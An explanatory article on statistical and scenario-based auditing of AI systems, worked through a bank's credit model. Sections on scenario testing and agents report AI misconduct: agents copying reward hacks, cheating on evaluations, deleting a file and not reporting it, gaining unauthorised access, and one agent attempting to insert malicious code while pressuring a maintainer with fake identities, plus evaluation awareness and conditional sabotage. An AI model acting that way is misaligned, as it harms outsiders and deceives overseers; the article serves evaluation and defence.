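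The method suits AI systems better than employers in one respect. Researchers testing employers had to vary the CVs, because an employer would notice two identical ones, but they can send identical CVs to a model that keeps no record of earlier queries. Testing a model still takes considerable work. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that auditors need dozens of matched CVs for each type of job and must repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

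Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a matched-pair audit of 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

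GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, and the largest was 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap.

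Four pairs that share an advertisement are not independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis treating each advertisement as a single unit, and reached the same conclusions. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, after which two of the smaller gaps were no longer significant. The comparison over time is the weak point, since only one of the models was released before 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models account for the reversal, which is plausible, but outputs alone cannot confirm it.

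An average gap can also hide a lot of inconsistency. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. These differences almost cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 0.16 points, so a tester who looked only at the gap would pass the model. Some of the differences may be random, and a tester could find out how many by submitting identical applications twice.

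### A worked example

Suppose the bank's test of "Mr" and "Ms" gave these results, which are invented:

| | "Ms" approved | "Ms" declined |
|---|---|---|
| **"Mr" approved** | 1,100 | 75 |
| **"Mr" declined** | 45 | 780 |

The model approved 1,175 applications with "Mr" and 1,145 with "Ms". The difference is 30 out of 2,000, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

Only the 120 pairs with different decisions reveal anything about the gap. If the title made no difference on average, they should split about evenly, with 60 favouring each title. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

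(75 − 45)² ÷ (75 + 45) = 900 ÷ 120 = 7.5

If there were no underlying gap, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006), so the bank can be fairly confident that the gap is real. Gao and colleagues add a small correction to the formula, which would give about 7.0 here and lead to the same conclusion.

To find out how large the gap might be, the tester computes its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample:

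√(75 + 45 − (75 − 45)² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 0.4 to 2.6 points. The test detected a gap, but because the bank's tolerance of 2 points falls inside the interval, the result does not establish whether the gap exceeds that tolerance.

The evidence from the 2,000 pairs is too weak to show whether the model complies, so the outcome depends on what the regulator presumes. If the regulator presumes compliance, the bank can go on using the model. If the regulator presumes non-compliance, the model is not cleared. If the proportions stayed the same, the bank would need about 9,200 pairs to bring the top of the interval down to 2 points.

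The bank could have anticipated this before it started. Suppose the true gap were 3 points, the model's decisions differed within 6% of pairs, and the bank capped the false positive rate at 5%. A test of 2,000 pairs would then have only about a 58% chance of showing that the gap exceeded 2 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 3,700 pairs.

Matching the applications made the test much more precise. If the bank had sent 2,000 applications with "Mr" and 2,000 unrelated ones with "Ms", the same approval rates would have given an interval from about −1.6 to 4.6 percentage points. The bank could not have told whether the model favoured either title.

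### When no test fails

Sometimes a tester looks for a failure that should never happen, such as an approval for an applicant who is legally too young to borrow, and finds none. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

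(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. A model that makes a million decisions could still fail nearly 1,000 times. Lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many tests. According to *R-BED* (2026), the exact formula requires 29 tests without a failure to put the rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1% and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

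Testing is a poor way to rule out very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful answers from a language model. If a model gives no harmful answers, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. But the same result lowers the odds that the rate is one in 1,000, rather than one in 2,000, by only about a quarter. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, recommends better-targeted tests over longer lists of prompts. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts are for telling those two rates apart. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones may be unknown for a new type of attack.

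The rule of three also depends on the tests being independent, which they often aren't. A tester might write 300 applications and make ten nearly identical versions of each. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 results count as only 300 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. Tests also aren't independent if an agent remembers earlier ones.

AI companies' published results raise the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's were counted by task, with 30 attempts at each. Neither OpenAI's number of attempts nor Anthropic's number of tasks can simply be used as *n* in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of tests is even less useful.

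Independent tests can still mislead if they don't resemble real use. A system could pass three thousand tests on salaried applicants and still fail often on self-employed ones.

### Stopping early

A tester who fixes the number of queries in advance may waste most of them on a model that is obviously biased. A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every query and stop once they are significant, because it accounts for the repeated checks. Doing the same with an ordinary test raises the false positive rate, since each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real gap.

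*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests models that use US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The audit checks whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differ by more than 5 percentage points. After each query, it compares the best-fitting explanation of the results so far in which the gap exceeds this tolerance with the best-fitting one in which it does not. The audit stops and fails the model if the results are at least 16 times as likely under the first explanation, or passes it if they are about 4.75 times as likely under the second. Otherwise it continues for up to 4,000 queries, after which the result is inconclusive.

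The table gives results for three audits, each run 20 times. The third audit compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, and had 3,362 cases available. The percentages count inconclusive results as incorrect.

| True gap | Average queries when stopping early | Correct when stopping early | Correct with all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
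| 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

Stopping early saved about 95% of the queries when the gap was large, but helped much less when the gap was close to the tolerance. The procedure rarely gave a wrong verdict, and in these three audits every incorrect result was inconclusive. The bank's 1.5-point gap is close to its 2-point tolerance, so a sequential test would save few queries there.

More access sometimes reduced the number of queries needed. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues used the models' raw numerical outputs instead of their yes-or-no predictions, the average for the 9.2-point gap fell from 2,349 queries to 708. Audits restricted to high earners showed no consistent benefit. The tests using raw outputs also measured gaps in those outputs, rather than gaps in the decisions.

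*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to guarantee a particular error rate, which Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim for their stopping thresholds. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis only after the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, whenever they stop testing.

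*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied this idea to services that forward users' requests to a language model but might secretly substitute another. In simulations, 30% of requests went to the substitute. The test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and 68 when it was a distinct model. When the models differed only in one setting, the test detected the change within 200 queries less than 1% of the time.

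### Repetition, wording and graders

Language models are harder to test because the same input can produce different outputs. Testing each prompt once can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, it will pass three tests in a row about 86% of the time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each prompt up to 100 times. In the first experiment, about 5.5% of answers failed even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, and about 7.6% failed at a temperature of 1. These are averages across prompts, so some prompts may have failed nearly every time and others never. In a second experiment, four models looked similar after three or fewer samples per prompt, but differed substantially in how often they failed when sampled more times.

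Repeating a question does not replace asking new ones. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. Suppose a tester asks *m* questions *k* times each. If *B* is the variation between questions and *W* is the variation between answers to the same question, the variance of the average score as an estimate of accuracy on all similar questions is:

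*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)

Repeating questions reduces only the uncertainty caused by a model answering the same question differently each time. If a model always gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong, asking each of 100 questions 30 times is no more informative than asking each of them once. NIST found that the balance between variation within questions and variation across questions differs even between tasks with similar scores. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on a set of logic problems and on a set of questions about tables, but their answers to any one question were more consistent for the tables.

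Wording also matters. Broadwater lists, as a common failure, models that refuse a harmful request but comply when the user rephrases it. A tester who uses only one wording will miss this. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) describes an audit in which a program generates random paraphrases of a question. After each one, the auditor updates a lower limit on how often rewording leaves the answer no worse. If 59 paraphrases in a row don't make the answer worse, the limit is about 95%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The result covers only the kinds of paraphrase the program produces, and a user trying to get round a refusal may think of others.

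Finally, testers have to decide whether each answer is acceptable. The bank's model returns a clear approval or refusal, but a chatbot's answer has to be judged, and testers with thousands of answers often use another language model as the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the grader's mistakes distort the score. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time will appear to be right 60% of the time, because 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%. A model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time. The gap between the two models therefore appears to be 24 percentage points when it is really 40.

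If testers know the grader's error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (measured score − share of incorrect answers accepted) ÷ (share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted)

For the first model, this gives (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of the same kind of answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with this grader and a measured score of 30%, narrowing the 95% interval to 10 percentage points took about 200 human-graded answers, even with unlimited machine-graded ones.

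Grader error also weakens the evidence from tests that find no failures. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a grader misses 30% of failures and reports none in 3,000 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1,000 in a million for only the failures the grader would have caught. The limit for all failures is about 1,400 in a million.

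## Scenario analysis: testing behaviour under chosen circumstances

A random sample of 2,000 loan applications could easily contain no self-employed parent who earned nothing for three months because of illness and has since gone back to work. If the bank wants to know how its credit model treats such applicants, it has to find or invent their applications and submit them to the model.

In scenario analysis, testers choose circumstances for their importance rather than their frequency. Random sampling is better for estimating an overall error rate. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, such as a 15% chance of a recession next year, whereas a scenario analyst assumes the recession and works out what the model would do in it.

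In scenario analysis, the tester chooses the circumstances first and then records whatever the model does in them, good or bad. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, searches for any failure. In spring 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to misbehave, and about 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). The organisers had chosen 44 harmful behaviours as targets, but contestants tried one attack after another until something worked. Their successes prove that the failures are possible, though the inputs may look nothing like what a customer would type.

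### From war planning to bank stress tests

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. There were no records of such wars, so he could not rely on past frequencies. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method, and by the early 1970s they were asking managers what they would do if oil exporters restricted supply, as they did in 1973.

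Bank regulators use quantitative scenarios in stress tests. The regulator describes a severe but plausible economy and calculates, or makes the banks calculate, what would happen to each bank in it. For its 2024 test, the Federal Reserve assumed that US unemployment would rise to 10% and house prices would fall by 36%. It estimated each bank's losses, subtracted them from the bank's capital and compared the remainder with the required minimum. It found that the 31 banks would lose about $685 billion in total and that all would stay above the minimum.

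The Federal Reserve wanted to know whether the banks would survive 10% unemployment; it was not forecasting that rate. Because the regulator writes one scenario for every bank, no bank can pick a mild one, and the results are comparable.

British regulators also require banks to run reverse stress tests. The bank assumes its business has failed, then works backwards to circumstances that could have caused the failure.

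### Starting from the people who could be hurt

Cathy O'Neil and co-authors work backwards in a similar way when they audit algorithms. Their article *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, advises auditors to identify failure scenarios for the people a system might hurt, and then work out how to monitor for those failures. This requires knowing who uses the system, on whom and for what purpose. A language model therefore needs a separate audit for each use, starting with the highest-stakes uses.

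One example is a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 because of its harmful focus on weight loss. Advice on cutting calories is ordinary for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A tester who asked members of the public to rate the answers could easily have approved the chatbot, while one who started by considering its most likely users would probably have thought of this failure straight away.

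O'Neil and co-authors keep these discussions non-technical and want affected communities and subject experts to take part. They record the results in an "Ethical Matrix", adapted from bioethics, which lists the stakeholders and their concerns. They imagined the stakeholders in their example, and acknowledge that a real matrix would require interviews.

A simple version for the bank's credit model might look like this:

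| Who could be hurt | How | Circumstances to test | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone returning to work after an illness | The model refuses a loan they could repay | Three months without income, then the old salary again; ten years of repayments on time | Same decision as without the gap |
| Someone already struggling with debt | The model approves a loan that makes things worse | High debts, falling income, a request for a large loan | Decline |
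| Someone whose credit file does not arrive | The model treats missing data as a bad record | The credit bureau's service returns nothing | No automatic decision; a member of staff takes over |

The bank should fill in the last column before it runs any tests, just as it should set the tolerance before a matched-pair test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners to establish what an audit of this kind needs. A tester has to specify the system, the changed conditions, the acceptable behaviour and the criterion for a pass. Evidence from one condition does not carry over to another, so an image classifier that works on noisy pictures might still fail on foggy ones.

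The practitioners suggested one requirement that was not in the studies, about components that somebody else controls. The missing credit file in the table is an example. It also shows why the bank should test its whole process as well as the model, because a model that can only approve or decline cannot hand a case to staff.

### Changing one circumstance at a time

If the model rejects the applicant who was ill, the bank can look for the reason with a sensitivity test. The tester first fills in the three missing months of income. If the model still rejects the applicant, the tester restores the gap and changes something else, such as employment status.

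Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the same principle to study cheating by teams of AI agents. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work, which in some experiments included a solution that cheated to pass an automated check. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was marked as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked as rejected. The label must therefore account for the difference in copying, but it can't account for all of the copying. Vaid concludes that merely seeing a cheat is enough to spread it.

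The tester also has to record how the system reached its result. A model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test, and a tester who kept only the final answer would record a pass. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do.

### Covering combinations of circumstances

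Changing one thing at a time can miss failures that need two circumstances together. Perhaps the model ignores a gap in a salaried applicant's income but refuses self-employed applicants with the same gap. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the bank chooses five circumstances, each with four levels:

- Work: salaried, self-employed, temporary contract or retired.
- Length of repayment history: under 1 year, 1–5 years, 5–10 years or over 10 years.
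- Existing debts, as a share of yearly income: none, 10%, 30% or 60%.
- Income over the past year: steady, rising, falling or interrupted.
- Loan requested: £1,000, £5,000, £15,000 or £30,000.

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A computer could submit them all quickly, but somebody would first have to decide the correct response to each one. If the system being tested is an agent, a single run might also take hours.

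The bank can cover every pair of levels with only 16 scenarios. Each cell in the table below represents one applicant, with their debts, income pattern and loan request.

| | Under 1 year | 1–5 years | 5–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Salaried** | None, steady, £1,000 | 10%, falling, £30,000 | 30%, interrupted, £5,000 | 60%, rising, £15,000 |
| **Self-employed** | 10%, rising, £5,000 | None, interrupted, £15,000 | 60%, falling, £1,000 | 30%, steady, £30,000 |
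| **Temporary** | 30%, falling, £15,000 | 60%, steady, £5,000 | None, rising, £30,000 | 10%, interrupted, £1,000 |
| **Retired** | 60%, interrupted, £30,000 | 30%, rising, £1,000 | 10%, steady, £15,000 | None, falling, £5,000 |

Each debt level, income pattern and loan size appears once in every row and once in every column. The tester has also arranged them so that any two from different categories, such as debts of 30% and a falling income, appear together in exactly one cell.

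No smaller set would work. Five circumstances form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 160. Each applicant covers 10 of these, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 applicants, and 16 are enough only if no two applicants share a combination.

The design can miss failures that need three circumstances at once. Suppose the model's only mistake is to approve self-employed applicants with falling incomes who ask for £30,000. In the table, the self-employed applicant with a falling income wants £1,000, the self-employed applicant who wants £30,000 has a steady income, and the applicant with a falling income who wants £30,000 is salaried. The model would handle all 16 cases correctly, and the bank would not discover the fault.

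The 16 scenarios cover 160 of the 640 combinations of three levels, or a quarter. Covering them all takes at least 64 scenarios, and covering every combination of four levels takes at least 256. Testers of ordinary software often test only pairs because one or two conditions can trigger most faults. That may be less true of a neural network, in which many inputs interact.

Covering every pair can still miss a fault that occurs only at an untested level, such as a loan of £20,000. If one of the 16 applicants could not exist in real life, the tester cannot simply delete that case, because no other applicant covers its 10 pairs. When a scenario fails, any of its circumstances could be responsible, so the tester has to go back to changing them one at a time.

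### Scenarios for AI agents

For an agent, a scenario consists of a task, a set of tools and an environment that responds to its actions. Suppose the bank's loan agent has to confirm an applicant's salary, but the employer does not answer its emails. The agent might ask the applicant for a payslip, which would be fine. It might also invent a confirmation, or tell the employer about the applicant's debts to get a reply. The tester decides in advance which actions are acceptable and then reads the whole record of each run.

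Gray Swan uses scenarios like this to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times.

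The results appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026 and covers 20 models on this test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported the figures for Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two Claude models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
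| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, but the averages do not show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could deal with the first case by not using the model for that kind of task, but in the second it would need to monitor the model on every task. The averages also do not estimate how often a model cheats in daily use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and weighted them equally.

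Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents a bank from checking how closely the scenarios resemble its own work. Any such rate also depends on how well the testers detect cheating. NIST searched old test records for cheating and warned that its figures reflected what its tool had detected and were not an absolute claim about any model.

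### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them real internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious one, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

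AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because with earlier models nobody was sure this instruction was necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether better information would have prevented the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added details indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the agent continue, using a simulator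 in place of the internet, or asked it direct questions about the situation.

With about four added details, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 details. With an explicit instruction not to attack also added, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A tester who only interviewed the model would have formed a much better opinion of it than one who watched it work. Five of the six other models tested this way showed a similar mismatch, although for some it depended on how the question was worded.

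The researchers added details in random groups of increasing size. The replays therefore show the effect of more evidence, but not which detail mattered most. Testing the details one at a time could have shown that, but would have required many more runs.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model did so in more than 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When they held back, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller.

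AISI could see this because it had access to the models' full written reasoning, which black-box access often does not include. A tester without that reasoning could remove the obstacle and run the scenario again. If GPT-5.5 then attacked, its original score would be much less reassuring.

### Failures that nobody thought of

A scenario can reveal only failures that could occur under the circumstances its author chose. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank had not been part of the previous year's stress test, but including it might not have helped much, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario combined a deep recession with very low interest rates.

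*Should you make your decisions on a WhIM?* (Echterhoff, 2023) observes that analysts often consider one scenario at a time and can get stuck in established patterns of thought. Echterhoff and colleagues built a tool that generates "what if" questions automatically. It resamples past records to imitate a hypothetical situation, such as fewer storms in a year of power cuts, and calculates the effect on an outcome such as the time needed to restore supply. This can draw attention to possibilities that an analyst overlooked, but because the tool relies on past records, it is unlikely to produce an event unlike anything in them.

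Language models can write scenarios too. Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated process to produce their 100 scenarios, with a Claude model running the simulations. This is a good way to get variety, though a model may have its own blind spots. Real incidents are probably the best source, since they include things no planner would have thought worth testing. Before July 2026, for example, few testers would have written a scenario in which an agent invents several people to put pressure on a stranger.

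### Why a pass has no probability attached

Passing 16 scenarios does not put an upper limit on a model's failure rate in real use. The rule of three does not apply, because the scenarios are not a random sample of real cases. Running one scenario many times does give an upper limit, but only for that scenario.

A bank can sometimes add the missing information from its records. If the circumstances do not overlap, the overall failure rate is the sum, across all of them, of:

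share of cases in which the circumstance arises × failure rate in that circumstance

Suppose the model wrongly refuses 40% of applicants who have had an income gap because of illness, and one applicant in 10,000 has had such a gap. This fault then causes about 40 wrongful refusals per million applications. The calculation leaves out every circumstance that the bank did not test. It also can't be done for a new kind of financial crisis, because nobody knows how often to expect one.

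In such cases the bank has to decide without a probability, as regulators do with stress tests. Regulators can require banks to hold enough capital for 10% unemployment without knowing how likely it is. Scenario analysis is less useful for reassurance. UK AISI found that two Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that this was not enough to conclude that they never would, partly because it had tested a limited number of scenarios. It has also raised the possibility that a sophisticated model would attempt sabotage only when confident of success, in which case an ordinary set of scenarios might never provide the right opportunity.

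### Surroundings that are unconvincing, or real

Testers usually have to simulate an agent's surroundings, because an agent that misbehaves in a real setting can hurt someone. If the simulation is poor, the agent may treat the exercise as a game. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. The researchers accept that it might have acted differently in a real setting, so its 32% result is hard to interpret.

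They still advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model has said that nothing is real. The July incident strongly supports this advice, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was not real. Good conduct deserves less trust if the model suspected a test, since evaluation awareness might be the reason for it. Anthropic also acknowledges that evaluations that predict real-world behaviour are difficult to build.

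The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and the fourth case was found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

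AISI, by contrast, had provided internet access deliberately. It now expects its testers to justify such access each time. It is also introducing checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the bank's loan agent, this could mean an email account that looks normal but delivers every message to the tester.

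### Stress tests for AI in finance

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises Britain's financial regulators, recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. These would test whether financial firms could cope with a market shock caused by AI. An ordinary stress test takes the shock as given and measures the losses, so it might not show whether the firms' own models had made the shock worse.

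Even a familiar scenario, such as a recession, is awkward to apply to an AI model. The bank's credit model has no input for the state of the economy, so a salaried applicant with the same income and debts gets the same decision in a boom and in a recession, even though they are more likely to lose their job in the recession. The bank could lower the incomes on a set of applications to match a recession and count how many the model still approves. To estimate its losses, it would also need to know how many of those borrowers would default. If the vendor built the model after the last recession, there may be no repayment records to show this.

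An AI-specific test could instead start with a failure of the technology. For example, a regulator could suppose that a company supplying credit models to dozens of banks releases a faulty update that makes the models approve almost every applicant. Each bank would have to show how soon it would notice, who could switch the model off and how it would handle applications in the meantime. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise in 2022, a cyber stress test in which firms had to respond to corrupted data in the payments system.

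Trading models would be harder to test. A regulator could give every firm the same simulated fall in share prices and ask what its models would sell. But if many models sold at once, prices would fall further and set off more sales. Adding up the firms' separate answers would understate the damage, so the regulator would need to simulate the firms together.

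## Microsimulation: running a model on a simulated population

Loan applicants affect one another much less than trading firms do, so the bank can simulate them separately and add up the results. The microsimulation would show how the credit model affects a whole population. Unlike ordinary input-output tests, it can also follow the same simulated people into later years.

### Orcutt's proposal and tax models

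The American economist Guy Orcutt proposed the method in *A new type of socio-economic system* (1957). Economic models at the time predicted totals, such as national income, but not how income was distributed among people. Orcutt pointed out that ignoring the distribution can make the totals wrong. Suppose 100 people each produce one unit of output if they have one or two units of input, and nothing if they have none. If everyone has one unit of input, total output is 100 units. If half have two units and half have none, total input is still 100, but total output is only 50.

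Taxes have the same property. Suppose the first £20,000 of income is tax-free and the rate above that is 20%. Two people who each earn £20,000 pay no tax, but if one earns £40,000 and the other earns nothing, the first pays £4,000. A government that knew only their total income could not predict how much tax they would pay.

Orcutt's solution was to simulate the individuals, households and firms themselves. Each has characteristics, such as age or income, and rules that use those characteristics to set the probability of an event. If a person has a 13.9% chance of an event this month, the computer draws a random number from 1 to 1,000, and the event happens if the number is 139 or lower. These events change people's characteristics, which changes their probabilities for the next month. The analyst then counts the simulated people as a census would count real ones. Orcutt gave a small example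 with men, women and married couples, in which people could marry, have children, divorce or die.

Analyzing tax and benefit policy became a standard use of these models. *Microsimulation*, an online textbook chapter, describes the basic method as constructing a sample that represents the population, applying the rules to each member, and aggregating the results. The simplest models are in effect tax-return software run on thousands of households. Running the old and new rules on the same households shows who would gain or lose from a reform and how much it would cost.

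A model like this is static because it applies the rules to a snapshot of the population. A dynamic model also simulates how people's lives change over time. To forecast pension costs, for example, a government needs to know how long people will have worked by the time they retire. Surveys seldom follow the same people for that long, so the model fills in the missing years by simulating job changes, marriages, illnesses and deaths.

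Agent-based models go further, because their members react to one another and to their surroundings. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) reviews how central banks use them to study the kind of chain reaction that makes trading models hard to test. In one Bank of England model, faster trading made sudden price crashes more common, while automatic pauses in trading made them rarer and smaller, which no one could have found by examining a single firm's trading rules.

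The boundary between microsimulation and agent-based modelling is blurred. Orcutt's simulated people married each other, which is a form of interaction, and some researchers use "agent-based" for any simulation of individuals. An auditor mainly needs to know whether interactions could change the result. The bank could probably ignore them for small personal loans, but not for mortgages in a town where it is the main lender, because refusing many buyers there could lower house prices across the town.

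### The opaque model as one sealed part

Microsimulation suits opaque models because it requires only black-box access. The computer submits each simulated person's application to the model and uses the decision it returns. The auditor writes the rest of the simulation, including the population, the effects of each decision and the passage of time. Other people can read those parts, dispute them, change them and run the simulation again.

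Benthall, Tschantz and colleagues (2021) make a similar case for agent-based models in *At the Boundary of Law and Software*. They argue that efforts to hold software accountable focus on the software and the regulations, and neglect the society in which the software operates. An auditor can detect bias from a system's inputs and outputs alone, but predicting its effects on people also requires a model of how they respond.

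The audit would go as follows for the bank:

1. Build a synthetic population of applicants from survey, census and credit data.
2. Submit each applicant to the credit model and record the decision.
3. Apply the consequences. A refused applicant might turn to a more expensive lender, miss a payment and end up with a worse credit record.
4. Move everyone forward a year, update their applications and submit them again.
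5. Add up the results for each group of interest, such as men and women.
6. Change the uncertain assumptions and repeat the whole exercise.

Following 200,000 applicants for ten years means submitting two million applications to the model, which the vendor might charge for or forbid. The bank could query the model on a smaller sample and build a simple imitation of it for the rest. The results would then depend on how good the imitation was, especially for unusual applicants, whom a small sample is most likely to miss.

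### Building a synthetic population

Census data cover nearly everyone but include few details about each person. Surveys of far fewer people provide more detail, but neither source is likely to contain everything on a loan application. Analysts combine such sources in several ways.

**Reweighting** keeps the real survey respondents but changes how much each one counts. Suppose 10% of people in a survey are self-employed, but the census shows the true share is 15%. The analyst counts each self-employed respondent as 1.5 people and everyone else as about 0.94. To match several characteristics, the analyst adjusts for each in turn and repeats the cycle until all the totals are close to the census figures.

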